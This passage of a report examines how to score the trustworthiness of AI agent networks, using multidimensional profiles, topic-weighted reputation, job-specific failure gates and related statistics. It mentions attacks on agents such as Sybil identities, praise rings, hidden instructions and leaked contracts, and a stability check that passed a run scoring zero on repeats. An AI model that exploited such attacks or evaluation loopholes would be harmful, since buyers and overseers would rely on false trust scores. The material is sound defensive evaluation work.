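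An agent can raise its identity score in the Trust Index by using a certificate that names a verified organisation, and its integrity score by publishing a signed description of itself. Both are good evidence about the participant, but neither shows how the agent behaves under attack. Any organisation can run a Trust Index, so two providers may score the same agent differently. A buyer who requires a minimum score should also name the provider.

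Reporting trust on separate dimensions doesn't improve poor evidence, and five invented numbers may look more convincing than one. The ratings in ERC-8004's registries already have tags for what they measure, yet most show no sign that the reviewer ever used the agent. Zhu and colleagues suggest distinguishing among capabilities that are declared by the agent itself, certified by a third party, observed during tasks, and supported by a long record. Labeling every result this way would at least let a buyer ignore the dimensions that rest on the agent's own word.

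### Reputation by topic

An agent's reliability can also depend on the subject of its work. Seliuchenko (2026), in *TrustFlow*, proposes giving each agent a reputation for many topics at once. Like Google's original method for ranking web pages, the system passes reputation along links, but only the part that is relevant to the job. The reputation of agent *j* is

$$R_j = \alpha \sum_i w_{ij}\, f(R_i, e_{ij}) + (1-\alpha)\,T_j + C_j$$

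Here *w* is the share of agent *i*'s dealings that go to *j*, *e* is the topic of their interaction, *T* is a starting value based on the agent's own published content, and *C* is evidence from outside the network. The constant *α* is 0.85. The function *f* selects the relevant part of agent *i*'s reputation. In the simplest version,

$$f(R, e) = \max(0,\, R \cdot e)\, e$$

Suppose an agent has a reputation of 0.8 in law and 0.1 in medicine. When it hires a translator for a legal job, it passes on a reputation of up to 0.8 in law and nothing in medicine. For a medical job, it passes on up to 0.1 in medicine. A buyer's query is also a set of topics, and the system ranks agents by how well their reputations match it.

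Seliuchenko tested the system on 50 agents in eight fields, with ten queries. Without an attack, 78% of the top five results came from the right field. None of four attacks, including Sybil identities and rings of agents that praise one another, reduced this by more than four percentage points. But ten queries give only 50 top-five results, so a four-point drop is two results. The measure is also a poor test of security, because a malicious medical agent counts as a correct result for a medical query. Two malicious agents ranked 39th and 42nd of the 50 despite sending 148 unwanted requests, which is better evidence of security.

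The five dimensions are still needed when trust is reported by topic, because a translator with an excellent reputation in law may still leak the contract. Measuring all five dimensions in each of eight topics would produce 40 results and require 8,000 attacked runs, at 200 per result. It makes more sense to divide a dimension by topic only where the topic is likely to affect the result. Information errors probably differ between legal and medical texts, but a check for expired permissions should work the same way for both.

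### Setting gates for a task

The company still has to decide whether to hire a network, so a profile doesn't remove the need to weigh one result against another. It lets the company do the weighing instead of the publisher of a score. The publisher has to choose weights without knowing the job, whereas the company knows whether the text is confidential and how much money the agents can spend.

That knowledge can determine the gates. Let *L* be the average loss per job that the company will accept from one dimension, *q* the chance that an attacker targets that dimension on a given job, and *c* the cost of a failure. The highest acceptable failure rate under attack is then

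$$f_{\max} = \frac{L}{q\,c}$$

Suppose the company accepts a loss of €2 per job and expects an attack on 1% of jobs. If a failure costs €1,000, the network may fail in up to 20% of attacked runs, so the gate is 80%. At €5,000, the gate is 96%. If the most the company can lose is €20, it doesn't need a gate. The attack rate *q* is usually a guess, and the gate is no more precise than that guess. If attacks were twice as common, the 80% gate would become 90%.

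The interval should count as well as the observed rate. The company can admit a network if the whole interval is above the gate, reject it if the whole interval is below, and ask for more runs if the gate lies inside. Applied to three jobs, this rule gives different answers for the same two profiles:

| Job | Authority gate | Gate for the other dimensions | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
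| Ordinary contract | 80% | 80% | Admit | Reject |
| Confidential merger contract | 96% | 80% | Reject | Reject |
| Public safety notice, paid in advance | None | 90% | More runs needed | Admit |

Network B is the better choice for the safety notice because an error in the text could be serious, whereas the text is public and the agents have no money to misuse. No single ranking of A and B is right for all three jobs.

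Registries can offer similar choices. The Agent Name Service has three levels of identity check, which Courtney and colleagues call Bronze, Silver and Gold, so that a buyer can require more proof for a riskier transaction. These levels set a threshold only for the participant dimension, so an agent with a Gold check could still have network B's problem with authority.

### Weighted sums with gates

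A weighted sum works well for choosing among networks that have passed the gates. The weights reflect the company's preferences, such as speed, price or extra safety. Different weights can still change which network ranks first, as Steinle showed for language models, but every network being ranked has met the minimum.

A weighted sum is a poor substitute for gates. To bring network B's average below 80%, the company would have to give authority about 43% of the total weight, which would leave little influence for anything else. Hood recommends formulas in which a low value for provenance or attestation dominates the score, but a non-linear formula doesn't guarantee this. Network B would still pass an 80% threshold with a geometric mean (88%) or a harmonic mean (85%). AgentAudit's cap is closer to a gate, though a reader who sees only the final score can't tell which component triggered it.

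### When gates reject sound networks

Requiring every dimension to pass makes mistaken rejections more likely. If a sound network passes each of five gates 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, it fails at least one with probability

$$1 - 0.95^5 \approx 23\%$$

If the errors always occurred together, for example because one unreliable grader judged every dimension, the figure would be 5%. To keep it at 5% with independent errors, a sound network would have to pass each gate about 99% of the time.

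More runs usually solve this problem. If the whole interval must be above 80%, a network tested with 200 runs per dimension needs at least 172 passes in each. A network with a true rate of 90% in all five dimensions would fall short in at least one about 13% of the time. With 400 runs per dimension, it would almost never fall short. A network whose true rate is close to the gate will still sometimes pass and sometimes fail. The company should decide in advance how many times an operator may retest, because with unlimited attempts almost any network near the gate will eventually pass.

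Adding gates doesn't make mistaken admission more likely. A network with a true authority rate below 80% must pass the authority gate to be admitted, and under the same rule this happens at most about 2.5% of the time, regardless of the network's results in the other dimensions.

These calculations assume that the test measures the right thing and that conditions stay the same, but neither is certain. Sediqin and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on each of 87 tasks, and its results varied on 25% of them. When they repeated this on 50 of those tasks with the same settings, results varied on 46%. A random selection of 50 tasks should have included about 13 unstable ones, but there were 23. A gate on stability could easily have passed the model in one round and failed it in the other.

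The wording of a gate can also let failures through. In the same study, a task counted as stable if its five repeats agreed with one another, whether or not they agreed with the original result. One Gemini run had a perfect recorded score but scored zero in all five repeats, so it cleared the stability check. It is one of the 19 passes that cleared all four checks.

### How people use single and multiple ratings

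A profile with more information is not necessarily more helpful to its readers, and most of the relevant research comes from other fields. Chen, Hong and Liu (2018), in *The Value of Multidimensional Rating Systems*, studied what happened when TripAdvisor added separate ratings for aspects of a restaurant such as food and service. Its overall ratings rose compared with ratings of the same restaurants on Yelp. Diners may have found restaurants that suited them better, but the new form may also have changed how people rated the same meal, so the higher ratings are only indirect evidence of better choices.

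In trials of food labels, a single grade has worked better for quick comparisons. Egnell and colleagues (2018), in *Objective Understanding of Front-of-Package Nutrition Labels*, asked people in 12 countries to rank foods by nutritional quality. Nutri-Score, which gives each product one letter from A to E, improved their rankings more than labels that showed fat, sugar and salt separately. But the task was to judge overall quality, which is what a single grade summarises. A product with a good grade and a lot of salt is still a bad choice for someone who has to avoid salt.

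The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, 2008) notes that a composite is easier to interpret than a long list of indicators but can hide serious failings in some dimensions. This guidance is based on experience with country rankings, not an experiment on readers.

The case for a profile is strongest for engineers, even without reader studies. They have to find and repair the fault, and they can't tell from an average of 90% whether to start with hidden instructions or with payments. Their main difficulty may be too little detail rather than too much.

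Buyers are more like the people in the food trials. They may have little time and no training in security, and some will skip a table with five intervals. A short result such as "rejected for confidential contracts: authority 55%, minimum 80%" gives them a decision and the reason for it, with the full profile available for anyone who wants to check. Unlike diners, who differ in taste, buyers mostly agree that leaks and wrong payments are bad. But they differ in how much each failure would harm them, so the short result has to name the job.

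A purchasing agent that follows fixed rules can make five comparisons as easily as one, because it doesn't have the limits of human attention. A language model that reads the profile and makes its own judgement is harder to predict. It might overlook the low authority result or be swayed by a confident description elsewhere in the profile. Studies of restaurant reviews and food labels can't show whether it would. It is safer to apply the gates in ordinary software before the model sees the candidates.

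A direct experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could show people a single score, a profile, or a profile with a short result, and ask them to choose a network for a described job. Since the researchers know each network's true failure rates, they can measure the loss from every choice and the time it took. Detecting a rise from 70% to 80% in the share of good choices, with 80% power, would take about 290 people per group. The same test works for purchasing agents if each one sees the candidates in several random orders. The jobs should include some where the single score points to the right network, since a test with only cases like network B would favour the profile.
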